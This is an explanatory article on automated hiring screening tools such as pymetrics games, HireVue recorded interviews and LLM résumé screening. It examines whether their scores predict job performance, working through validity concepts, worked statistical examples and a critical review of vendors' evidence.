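# Automated hiring screening tools and the evidence on whether they predict job performance

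## What hiring screening tools do and what predictive validity means

Automated hiring screening tools are programs that score, rank or filter job applicants before a person decides whom to interview or hire. Vendors, the companies that build the tools and sell them to employers, base the scores on short computer games, recorded interviews, résumés or online profiles. Their central claim is that applicants who score well will tend to do the job well.

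The idea that tests can reveal ability is older than hiring software. Industrial psychology took shape around it in the early 1900s, and the US government used such tests on its soldiers in both world wars, as Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) recount in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*. The evidence for today's tools varies a good deal by product. Some have failed simple tests that outsiders ran. For others, nobody has published a test, so it is unclear whether they work. A few predict performance modestly in peer-reviewed studies, though that can still be well short of what the vendor advertised.

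### From application to decision

Hiring runs roughly from sourcing (building a pool of candidates) through screening and interviewing to a final selection, and the tools are used mostly for screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such process, using records from the vendor pymetrics that cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

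After someone applied for one of those positions, the employer sent them to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics built to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. A model then converted the results into a score between 0 and 1. The company had fitted this model partly to the gameplay of the employer's own staff. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received "do not recommend". If the applicant applied for another pymetrics-screened job within 330 days, pymetrics reused the same gameplay results.

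The display recruiters saw varied by employer. Some employers had the recommended group split in two, so that applicants appeared as red, yellow or green in the recruiting software, and some preferred five tiers. Other tools give a ranked list with no fixed cut-off, and the recruiter works down it until there are enough people to interview.

A person formally makes the decision, but in practice much of the outcome depends on the software's cut-off, because the average position in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. People seem to overrule the software more often when the pool is small. Earlier research they cite found applicants from the bottom half of a ranking on the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. In a survey reported by the trade publication HR Dive, only 26%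 of companies required human oversight for every rejection.

### The main kinds of product

Some screening tools use games, and others use recorded interviews. In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions alone in front of a camera or microphone, at any hour, and software scores the recording. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019 and found that 6 offered games, 6 offered video analysis and 11 offered questionnaires, with several offering more than one type. A score can be based on very little material. One vendor, 8 and Above, profiled candidates on more than 60 traits from video, and its website displayed a sample profile based on a 30-second recording.

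Other products infer personality from documents the applicant wrote for different purposes, such as a résumé or a professional networking profile. The applicant takes no test and may not know that a personality profile exists. Raghavan and colleagues excluded vendors that only collect candidate information from other sources, so the 18 vendors they counted do not represent this part of the market.

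Résumé-matching software splits a résumé into fields (employers, dates, degrees, skills), a step called parsing, and compares them with a job description to produce a match score. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces how developers moved from such comparisons to models that learn from past behaviour on recruiting platforms, such as who applied and who got a reply. It points out that this behaviour reflects several factors. A candidate may have had no reply because of weak qualifications, because the recruiter preferred someone else, or because the recruiter never saw the profile. A high match score can therefore show that a candidate resembles people whom recruiters used to contact without showing that the candidate will do the job well.

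The newest products use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An employer can give a model two résumés and a job description and ask which candidate is stronger, or have it conduct the interview. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that many organisations compare résumés using a general-purpose model that hasn't been adapted for hiring, but they can't confirm this because companies keep such arrangements secret. Some developers also build recruiting agents, which search for candidates and choose their own next steps.

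Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary widely depending on who runs the survey. SHRM, the US professional association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. Companies that sell products in this market report much higher figures. Resume Genius (2026), a résumé company, found that 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment, most often to screen résumés (58%). MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) put the use of AI in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a survey of 1,000 US HR employees. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported a poll by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, in which 52% of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries said they already used AI interviews.

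These surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and 31% of the organisations in SHRM's sample had no AI and no plans for it. SHRM's 27% seems the most cautious estimate for employers overall, but it includes AI used to schedule interviews and place job adverts as well as to score people. Applicants probably encounter these tools more often than the share of employers using them suggests, because large employers use AI more. In the SHRM survey, 60% of extra-large organisations used it somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. These figures are not evidence that the tools work, and 56% of SHRM's respondents said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

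### Criterion, content and construct evidence

US practice accepts three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is valid, all of which appear in the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). In October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

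Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with an outcome on the job, called the criterion, such as a supervisor's rating, sales, or how long the person stays. Choosing a criterion is hard because many companies keep patchy records of performance. Raghavan and colleagues note that a vendor may have to work with whatever data the employer has.

Content evidence for a screening test comes from the test's resemblance to the job. A coding exercise for programmers is a sample of the work, and the employer can defend it by showing that programmers in this job write that sort of code. A game has little evidence of this kind because playing it rarely resembles the job.

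Construct evidence concerns a trait behind job performance, such as leadership or grit. It must show both that the tool measures the trait and that the trait matters for the job in question. Raghavan and colleagues add that the first is hard to check because the results of established tests for the same trait do not match perfectly, which leaves no clear standard for judging a new tool.

Criterion evidence is the most direct kind of evidence for the claim that vendors make, but computer scientists sometimes use the term differently. Castleman and colleagues took 186 real job descriptions, had language models write résumés to fit them, and then added or removed qualifications so that one résumé in each pair was better by construction. They asked nine models, including the two that had written the résumés, to pick the stronger candidate, and called the share of correct picks "criterion validity".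 Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model and one of the two writers, got 96% of the pairs right. This is a fair test of whether a model can read two résumés and notice a missing qualification, but it doesn't measure job performance. Castleman and colleagues say that a high result is necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

### Correlation, and two ways to obtain one

Criterion evidence usually arrives as a correlation, a number that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 0, knowing one helps not at all in guessing the other. At 1, it allows a perfect prediction. When one measure is a screening score and the other is the criterion, the correlation is the tool's validity coefficient. (Correlations can also be negative, in which case the employer would do better to hire the low scorers.)

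There are two ways to collect the data. In a concurrent study, the vendor or employer tests incumbents (current employees in the job) and compares their scores with their present performance. This can take a few weeks. In a predictive study, researchers score applicants and later measure the performance of those the employer hired. This takes months or years, but it tests predictive validity itself, which is how well scores taken before hiring track a criterion measured later on the job.

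A concurrent study, which tests current employees, differs from real hiring in several ways. Current employees have had time to learn the work and have less at stake in the test than applicants do. Those who did badly at the job may have left. Raghavan and colleagues also ask whether the employees who find time to take an assessment resemble the applicants who will later take it. A concurrent coefficient is therefore an indirect estimate of how well the test predicts applicants' job performance, and it could be too high or too low.

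A study can correctly collect scores before outcomes and still choose an outcome that is an imperfect measure of job performance. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had a commercial AI tool score recorded interviews from real applicants for technology jobs. They then used LinkedIn to check 12 months later whether the applicants had found jobs and how senior those jobs were. These outcomes are interesting to predict, but they reflect what other employers thought of the applicants at least as much as how well the applicants worked.

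Reliability limits how large a validity coefficient can be. It is the extent to which a measure gives the same person the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If someone plays the same games on Monday and Thursday and gets very different scores, at least one of those scores is mostly noise, which does not predict performance. The criterion, the measure of job performance, can also be unreliable. If two supervisors disagree about an employee, their ratings cannot both be a good guide to that employee's performance. In standard test theory, the observed coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so if a score and a rating each have a reliability of 0.6, the ceiling is 0.6. A highly reliable measure can still predict performance poorly. Height, for example, can be measured very consistently but would be a poor basis for screening accountants.

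Range restriction is the narrowing of scores that occurs because employers measure job performance only for the people they hire. Suppose a tool's scores correlate with performance at 0.24 across all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring fifth. Scores differ little among those hires, so the correlation drops to about 0.11 even though the tool has not got worse. Researchers can apply formulas to estimate the correlation for the whole applicant pool, and how they do so can change the reported validity a great deal.

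### What a coefficient of 0.24 is worth

In a simple example, 500 people apply for a job and the employer hires the 100 with the highest scores. Success means performing better than the median applicant, so 250 of the 500 would succeed. The example assumes that scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve and that the link between them is equally strong at every score level.

If the coefficient is 0, the scores are irrelevant and the 100 hires amount to a random draw, so about 50 of them succeed. With a coefficient of 0.24 the calculation goes like this, measuring everything in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

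1. The top fifth of a bell curve starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average. Its average member sits 1.40 above.
2. Multiplying by the coefficient gives that person's expected performance: 0.24 × 1.40 = 0.34 standard deviations above the average applicant.
3. People with identical scores still differ in how they perform. The spread around the expected value is √(1 − 0.24²) = 0.97, almost as wide as the spread among all applicants.
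4. The expected performance is therefore 0.34 ÷ 0.97 = 0.35 of these slightly smaller units above the line between success and failure. On a bell curve, about 63% of cases lie above a line that far below the centre.

Repeating the calculation for everyone in the top fifth, instead of just its average member, gives almost the same answer (63.4%). The employer therefore gets about 63 successes in 100 hires, compared with 50 if it hired at random. With a coefficient of 0.4, the same steps give an expected performance of 0.56, a remaining spread of 0.92 and, over the whole top fifth, between 72 and 73 successes per 100 hires.

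| Validity coefficient | Successes among 100 hires | Would have succeeded, among 400 rejected | Chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.24 | 63 | 187 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 72–73 | 177–178 | 63% |

The middle row's thirteen extra successes per hundred hires can be attractive to an employer. A company that hires 1,000 people a year under these conditions would have roughly 130 more who work out. The gain shrinks if the employer has to be less selective. If it had to take half the applicants instead of a fifth, the same tool would give about 58 successes in 100. The gain is also measured against choosing applicants at random, which is not how most companies hire. If a company's interviews or work samples already do better than chance, adding the tool may produce far fewer than thirteen extra successes per hundred hires.

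Of the 400 applicants the employer rejected, 187 (47%) would have succeeded. An applicant who outscored 90% of the pool has about a 62% chance of success, and one who outscored only 10% still has about a 38% chance. Squaring the coefficient of 0.24 shows that the score accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance between people. The errors average out for an employer making many hires, but not for an individual applicant, who has one application judged against one cut-off.

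Even with a much better tool, one with a predictive validity of 0.4, 44% of the rejected applicants would still have succeeded. So a vendor can truthfully say that its scores predict performance, but a recruiter who reads a red label as "this person can't do the job" is making a serious mistake.

### What a convincing test would look like

In a well-designed predictive validity study, every applicant takes the assessment, but recruiters hire as usual without seeing the scores. Before any results come in, the researchers choose the measure of job performance and the date on which they will collect it, so that nobody can later pick an outcome because it happens to correlate with the scores. After six months or a year, supervisors who have never seen the scores rate the people hired, or the company pulls its sales figures. The researchers then calculate the correlation between scores and performance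 and publish it, whatever the result, along with the number of people it is based on.

Keeping the scores out of the hiring decision means that low scorers get hired too, which keeps the range of scores wide. It also prevents supervisors from rating new employees more generously because the software scored them well. The test is still imperfect because the employer's usual methods don't select a random sample of applicants, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. Hiring at random would fix that, but few employers would agree to it.

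The other difficulty is sample size. With 100 hires, an observed coefficient of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05, which is nearly useless, to 0.42, which is very good. With 400 hires, the range narrows to roughly 0.15 to 0.33. To run such a study, an employer would need to recruit several hundred people into similar jobs, pay for an assessment, and leave the scores unused for a year.

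## What vendors told employers and what they published

Very few vendors had published anything resembling such a study when Raghavan and colleagues searched their websites in April 2019. The websites show what employers could read before buying a tool and which evidence vendors chose to present, but they can't prove that a tool works.

### Eighteen vendors in April 2019

Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 companies. They took the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups from Crunchbase, a business database, and added 22 companies from two reports on hiring technology. They removed 39 companies without an English-language website, then those that offered no assessment at the screening stage, such as job boards. That left 45. They then excluded 22 that either made no obvious use of prediction or had no explicit assessment, and 5 that gave too little information to classify. Of the remaining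 18, 14 had no more than 50 employees.

Eight of the 18 vendors built models from data on the client's own past and current employees. The client chose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. Another seven tailored an assessment to the job without using such data. At Koru and Plum.io, for example, experts read the job description and decided which of a fixed set of traits mattered most for the job. An employer can buy this kind of "fit" score without anyone having compared it with how people in the job perform.

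The websites had little on validation:

| What the website offered on validation | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13, including HireVue, Harver, Knockri and myInterview |
| A claim to have validated the tool | ActiView, Plum.io |
| Some description | Koru |
| One small case study | pymetrics |
| Several studies | Good&Co |

Good&Co's studies were fairly rigorous, but they covered only the psychometric part of the product, which measures traits. The company published nothing similar for the algorithm that turned those traits into a "culture fit" recommendation, which is what an employer would act on. HireVue called its product "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its website but gave no information there on how it had established that.

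Vendors said much more about bias. Fifteen of the 18 mentioned it, and seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for one demographic group than for the group selected most often. Raghavan and colleagues suggest a legal reason for the imbalance. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact. If a vendor evens out the selection rates, its clients have no legal need for a validity study and can decide whether to run one on business grounds.

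The reviewers read only public material and did not ask for sales demonstrations, so they would have missed any reports vendors gave clients privately. Thirteen vendors showed the public nothing, but some of them may still have run studies. The count also describes only one month in 2019. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022), a later and smaller check of bias claims rather than validity, found that five of ten video-interview tools from a 2020 trade list claimed to reduce bias without giving evidence.

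### HireVue's 25,000 data points

HireVue, a Salt Lake City company that sells recorded interviews, told employers on an undated help page that its algorithm analysed around 25,000 data points, more than a person could take in, and compared each candidate with top performers in the same position. The data covered the candidate's words, tone of voice, speed of speech, facial expressions and eye movements. HireVue called this approach validated but didn't explain on the page how it had been validated.

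A second undated version of the HireVue page, presumably the later one, says the software scores only language, yet still puts the number of data points at around 25,000. HireVue may have added enough language measures to replace the facial and vocal ones, but the page doesn't say so. The number of inputs doesn't measure accuracy, and a large number can even be a warning sign, because a model trained on thousands of inputs from only a few hundred employees has many chances to pick up coincidences.

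HireVue also used the second version to advise employers whose recruiters disagreed with a score. It told them that in most such cases the model's assessment is better than the recruiter's, because the model is unbiased and uses more data. It acknowledged that a model can be wrong and that each one has an estimated error rate, but the page gives no figure. A recruiter who follows this advice will seldom treat a disagreement as evidence against the software.

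HireVue had more than 700 customers at the start of 2021, but only about 20% of them used its predictive scoring, according to its chief executive, Kevin Parker (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). The other companies had people watch the videos.

### The 2019 complaint and the end of facial analysis

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. One charge was that HireVue deceptively denied using facial recognition while advertising that it analysed facial expressions to measure qualities such as emotional intelligence. Many people take "facial recognition" to mean identifying someone from their face, which HireVue was not accused of doing. EPIC relied on the commission's wider definition, which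 includes software that interprets expressions.

EPIC's other main charge was that HireVue acted unfairly by judging people with secret, unproven algorithms and not letting them see their scores. This charge is more relevant to validity, but it rests on a lack of evidence that the software worked. EPIC had not tested the software or shown that it failed.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to SHRM. The company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Parker added that visual analysis wasn't worth keeping given the public concern about AI. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came a year after its complaint.

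HireVue's figures for how much facial expressions contributed to its assessments are hard to reconcile at first sight. According to EPIC, the company said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

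Both could be true, because a signal's weight in the score is different from how much it adds to accuracy. If candidates who smile also tend to give better answers, their faces and words carry much of the same information. A model may then give facial data substantial weight, yet lose almost no accuracy when developers remove it. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. This is a problem for candidates whose faces and words don't align, such as someone whose disability affects their facial movements. Up to 30% of their score could have depended on a signal that added almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy.

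The announcement covered only facial analysis. HireVue still used intonation and behaviour, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), and Zuloaga described pauses and tone of voice as small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes a narrower system, in which another company's software transcribes the answers and HireVue's models score only the transcript, without analysing the video or the sound of the voice.

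### What a face can reveal

Critics of facial analysis relied heavily on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which Raghavan and colleagues also cite. The review examined the common belief that certain facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry and rarely when they aren't, across cultures and situations.

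The evidence did not support the claim that facial movements reliably reveal emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same movement can also accompany several emotions, so a candidate who scowls might just be concentrating.

A hiring tool that reads emotion from a face would also have to infer a lasting trait from that passing emotion, and job performance from the trait. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* by Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argues that attempts to read inner states from the face have largely failed to show scientific validity, and that they do not support vendors' claims about job performance.

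This research counts most against claims to measure emotional intelligence or similar traits from video, and less against purely statistical claims, because a model could link smiling to sales without anyone knowing what the smile meant. HireVue reported a correlation between facial movements and performance in some customer-facing jobs, but its own estimate of the gain was very small.

### The "snake oil" critique

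Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made the broadest version of the critics' case in *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*, a November 2019 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He accepted that AI was making fast progress at perception, such as recognising faces or reading medical scans, and improving at automating judgments, such as spam detection. He considered predicting people's futures, including their job performance, fundamentally dubious. He called a product that rated applicants from a short video "an elaborate random number generator".

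In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction from thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs. This is a good reason to doubt that more data points lead to better predictions about people's lives, but the challenge did not test hiring tools or include job performance among its outcomes.

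Calling a tool a "random number generator" literally means that its validity coefficient is zero, but Narayanan had not measured the coefficient of any vendor's tool. *AI Snake Oil*, the 2024 book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, uses "AI snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. This wording is easier to defend because it also covers a tool that predicts performance slightly but far less well than its vendor promises.

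Sloane and colleagues criticize how auditors check these tools. Auditors usually ask whether software works as its developers intended and whether it treats demographic groups alike, but neither question addresses the assumption that makes the score meaningful. Sloane and colleagues propose that auditors also record the assumptions about people behind each tool and where those ideas come from, and they do this for four products using public information. Among them, Codility, which sets coding exercises, is based on the assumption that performance on a coding test predicts job skills. Pymetrics is based on the assumption that gameplay predicts success at work. Humantic, which infers personality from a résumé and from LinkedIn and Twitter profiles, is based on the assumption that personality predicts fit with a job.

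Listing these assumptions is useful because some are clearly safer than others. The historical argument is weaker evidence. Sloane and colleagues trace the idea behind pymetrics to eugenics, the early twentieth-century movement that treated ability as inborn. An idea with an ugly history can still produce scores that correlate with performance, and only performance data can show whether these scores do.

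Drage and Mackereth studied the marketing of three video-interview vendors, HireVue, Retorio and myInterview, by searching their websites and white papers for terms such as "bias" and "diversity". Retorio advertised that it could infer personality from speech, gestures and tiny facial movements, and that its models were blind to age, gender and skin colour. In support, it said it compared average personality scores across demographic groups and adjusted them where they differed. Groups can have equal averages even if every individual score is wrong, so this check doesn't show whether the scores are accurate.

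Drage and Mackereth argue that hiring software helps create the ideal candidate that vendors say it finds, because somebody has to decide which words and gestures count as signs of a good employee. They worked from promotional text and did not examine the technology. German and American journalists tested Retorio and myInterview by changing details such as a candidate's glasses, the bookshelf behind them or the language they spoke.

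### The vendors' reply

Vendors answer that people are poor judges too. HireVue said in its statement that interviewers have different preferences, and that the same interviewer may judge differently depending on the time of day, so equally able candidates can get different results by luck. Parker told SHRM that some retail customers interview thousands of people a day, and that human interviewers could not evaluate so many consistently. Mike Hudy, HireVue's chief science officer, argues in TechTarget's *Understanding the science behind AI-based hiring assessments* that a fair evaluation would compare the tools with the résumés and unstructured interviews employers otherwise rely on.

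Consistency is an advantage, but software can also make the same errors consistently, and HireVue's current interview software was trained to reproduce human ratings. The company trained about 60 raters to score answers on a five-level scale with written descriptions of each level, and two or three raters scored each answer. On test answers not used in training, the software's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, based on 99,411 rated responses.

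Several trained people using a written scale should be more consistent than one tired manager, so it isn't contradictory to criticise human interviewers and then imitate human raters. But an employer could train its own interviewers the same way, so a structured interview scored by people is a tougher and fairer comparison than an informal chat. Any mistake the raters share also passes into the software. HireVue claims that its scores lack the raters' unconscious biases, and it does adjust its models to reduce differences between groups, but this adjustment can't show that no bias remains.

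The 0.69 is evidence of convergent validity, meaning agreement between a score and another measure of the same trait. It shows that the software rates communication or adaptability much as trained raters do, but it does not show whether those ratings predict job performance. This claim differs from the promise on the old help pages to find people who resembled an employer's top performers.

HireVue relies on established occupational psychology to connect the ratings to the job. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a company white paper, cites a century of research in which structured interviews and tests of mental ability predict performance, and presents recorded interviews and games as new formats for these methods. Pymetrics emphasized novelty more in its pitch. *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work* (Polli, Kassir and colleagues,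 2021), an MIT research brief, has four pymetrics employees and one MIT neuroscientist among its authors.

The older research is a good reason to ask every applicant the same job-related questions. It doesn't establish that a particular program scores the answers well, which requires separate evidence for each program.

### The studies HireVue published in 2021

The white paper by Leutner and colleagues has a table of six studies of HireVue's interview assessments, considerably more than Raghavan and colleagues found on the company's website two years earlier.

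| Job | Criterion | Study type | Initial sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Safety behaviour | Concurrent | 710 | 0.34 |
| Call-centre sales | Sales performance | Predictive | 404 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associate | One-year retention | Predictive | 696 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representative | Sales performance | Predictive | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | Predictive | 53,194 | 0.49 |
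| Tutor | Clients' ratings | Predictive | 6,345 | 0.35 |

The white paper summarises these as correlations of 0.25 to 0.49 with "job-related outcomes". The highest figure comes from the flight attendant study, which has by far the largest sample but measured hiring outcomes, not job performance. Without that study, the range is 0.25 to 0.42.

If these correlations hold up, they are useful to an employer, and all of them exceed the 0.24 in the earlier worked example. The table omits much of what a reader needs to judge them. It gives the initial sample but not how many people had a measured outcome at the end. The white paper mentions cross-validation (testing a model on people left out of its training) as part of the company's general method but does not specify whether the six correlations come from such people. HireVue also chose these studies as examples, and the examples a company picks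 for a white paper are likely to look better than its average study.

HireVue has since published a peer-reviewed validation paper, in 2024, and hired outside auditors. One auditor, Landers, compared the company's methods with professional standards in *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2020).

### Claims in 2025 and 2026

Much of the current marketing concerns time and money. HireVue claims in a headline on its website that the bank Emirates NBD saved 8,000 hours and $400,000 on job interviews. Such savings may well be real, but an employer would save as many hours by choosing candidates at random. In its 2025 statement, HireVue also reports that 80% of the 1.5 million candidates who gave feedback enjoyed the experience. This is useful to an employer that cares about its reputation, but it isn't evidence about who will do the job well. Drage and Mackereth found similar success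 stories, emphasising potential and inclusivity, about Unilever and the Co-operative Bank.

HireVue now criticises the rest of the industry for lacking evidence. In a company announcement carried by Utah Business (2025), Hudy described "a market crowded with unproven claims". Hudy told TechTarget that HireVue had done over a thousand validation studies, and that these compare what an assessment measures with outcomes after hiring. The company's science page, *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, gives figures of more than 1,300 validation studies and more than 75 peer-reviewed publications.

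The page lists none of the 1,300 studies. One page of HireVue's public *Research* list has nine titles, including papers on how applicants react to virtual interviews, a new creativity test and games for autistic job seekers. Two of the nine are the company's own white papers, *HireVue's Assessment Science* and *The Next Generation of Assessments* (Mondragon, Leutner and colleagues, 2021). A study that HireVue publicized in 2025 followed 11,072 restaurant managers, but it examined whether internal promotion makes people more likely to leave, not HireVue's scores.

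Even if all 75 publications were validation studies of HireVue products, they would cover less than 6% of the 1,300 claimed studies, unless some of them pool many studies. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word for most of the claimed studies. There can be an honest reason for this, since the performance data belong to clients who may not want them published. One possible solution is to name the industry and the job but not the employer, as the 2021 table does.

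The science page gives two headline results. The first is that high-scoring candidates are more than three times as likely to receive high performance ratings. HireVue doesn't define a high score or a high rating, or say whom it compares the high scorers with, and the ratio depends heavily on these choices. In the earlier worked example, with a coefficient of 0.24, if a "high" rating means the best tenth of performers, about 17% of the people in the top fifth of scores would get one, compared with about 5% of those in the bottom fifth. A tool that predicts performance only modestly would therefore produce a ratio of 3.4.

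The second result, from nearly a million retail hires, is a 33% difference in retention over 180 days between the best-fit and worst-fit candidates. This could mean 33 percentage points, or it could mean a relative difference, such as 60% staying instead of 45%, which is a much smaller gap. Either way, the comparison leaves out the candidates between those two groups.

Other vendors also cite private evidence. One told SHRM that its analysis of candidates' word choices rested on its "own comprehensive validation study" and on published research about personality and motivation.

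Vendors use the word "validation" even more loosely for their newest products. HireVue's AI Interviewer uses several AI agents to write the questions, hold the conversation and score the answers. The science page has a section headed "Validity of evaluation", which describes tests of whether the scoring agent scores candidates consistently. These tests measure the reliability of the scores but don't establish their validity.

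HireVue launched another product, Assessment Builder, in February 2026. Its AI reads a job description and helps a recruiter build an assessment for the role, even one the employer seldom fills. HireVue advertises it as based on "proven capabilities that drive validated post-hire outcomes". An employer that fills a post twice a year has too few hires to test predictive validity directly. The evidence for such roles has to come from other jobs at other companies, so its value depends on how similar those jobs are and on studies that the employer usually can't read.

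## How the choice of data can make a useless tool look accurate

A vendor can honestly report an impressive accuracy figure for a tool that predicts nothing, because the figure depends on whom the vendor tests, whom it compares them with and what it counts as success. The vendor can choose any of these poorly without acting in bad faith, and often the employer has no other data to offer.

### Comparing employees with outsiders

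Pymetrics built its models by comparing an employer's staff with people from outside the company. According to Bommasani and colleagues, each model learned from the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job and from random profiles in the pymetrics database. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of the company's source code, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to the paper, the employees were typically 50 to 100 high performers, and pymetrics chose the outside profiles to approximate the likely applicant pool. Pymetrics used only these two groups to fit the model.

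The model therefore learns to tell an employer's good staff from everybody else. The employer wants it to tell people who would do the job well from people who would do it badly, but nobody knows how the people in the database would have done, and some might have been excellent. Other vendors take a similar approach. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, divides game-based tools into those that estimate particular competencies and those that look for similarity to desirable people, such as current employees.

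A common measure of how well a model separates two groups is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person from the group it is meant to find than to a random person from the other group, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Suppose that 80% of an employer's high performers share some trait that shows up in the games, and that 30% of the people in the database have it. A model that uses this trait and nothing else gives everyone one of two scores, so there are four possible pairs:

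| Employee | Outsider | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | Lacks it | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | Employee scores higher |
| Has the trait | Has it | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | Tie |
| Lacks the trait | Lacks it | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | Tie |
| Lacks the trait | Has it | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | Outsider scores higher |

Adding half of the ties (0.19) to 0.56 gives an AUC of 0.75. If the trait has no connection with performance, 80% of the employer's weakest staff will have it too. The model's AUC for distinguishing strong employees from weak ones is then 0.5, no better than chance, and its validity coefficient is zero.

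A bank that has always recruited from the same few universities could easily have staff who play the screening games alike for reasons unrelated to how well they do their work. A model trained on their results would then learn the bank's old recruiting habits.

A useful tool can have a lower AUC than this useless one. A tool with a coefficient of 0.24, as in the earlier worked example, separates the better half of performers from the worse half with an AUC of about 0.61. A buyer who sees 0.75 from one vendor and 0.61 from another needs to know which groups each vendor compared.

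Testing the model on employees held out of its training doesn't expose the problem. Pymetrics trained each model on 80% of the employees and checked whether it could pick out the other 20%, then repeated this with different splits. Pymetrics refers to "concurrent criterion-related validity metrics" in company documents that Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Holding out employees guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. But in the example, the held-out employees have the irrelevant trait as often as the others, so the AUC stays at 0.75.

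This design can't establish whether pymetrics's models were valid. An employer's good staff may differ from outsiders partly in qualities the job requires, and a model that picks up those qualities would predict performance. Researchers with access to the company's data could not settle the question. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicant quality or the models' validity. The auditors did not examine whether the games relate to job performance, a question they considered beyond their abilities as computer scientists. Pymetrics's procedure included checking later how the people its clients hired had performed, and results from that check would be much better evidence.

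The remedy is to compare people who do a job well with people who do the same job badly. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a model like this that learns from current employees' résumés and sales figures. The comparison requires more people than most employers can supply. With 50 strong and 50 weak performers, a worthless score will get an AUC anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61 by luck, so the employer could not distinguish it from a tool with a coefficient of 0.24. About 110 of each would give the employer a four-in-five chance of detecting a tool that good. Weak performers are also hard to find, because some have left and the rest may not want to take part in a study of poor performance.

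A hiring platform in Mexico has collected data that allow such a comparison. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, used its records from three large employers: a consumer goods company, a coffeehouse chain and a retail chain. As each employer joined the platform, its new hires (8,119 across all three) answered 42 questions about themselves, and the employer recorded who was still there after 90 days. The researchers trained a separate model for each employer to distinguish people who stayed from people who left. On people not used in training, the AUCs were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91.

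These values are remarkably high for a short questionnaire, and other researchers should try to reproduce them before treating them as typical. They also concern how long people stay, which is only one part of doing a job well. But the comparison is the right one, because the same employer had hired everyone in it.

### Testing people who already have the job

A concurrent study collects its answers from employees, but the tool will later score applicants, who have a reason to present themselves well. Alidaee and colleagues give a sample item similar to the Mexican platform's questions: "I have an easy time following every instruction given to me." An employee with nothing at stake might admit to disagreeing, but an applicant can see which answer the employer wants. If nearly every applicant gives that answer, the item will barely distinguish between them, even if it separated good employees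 from bad ones in the study.

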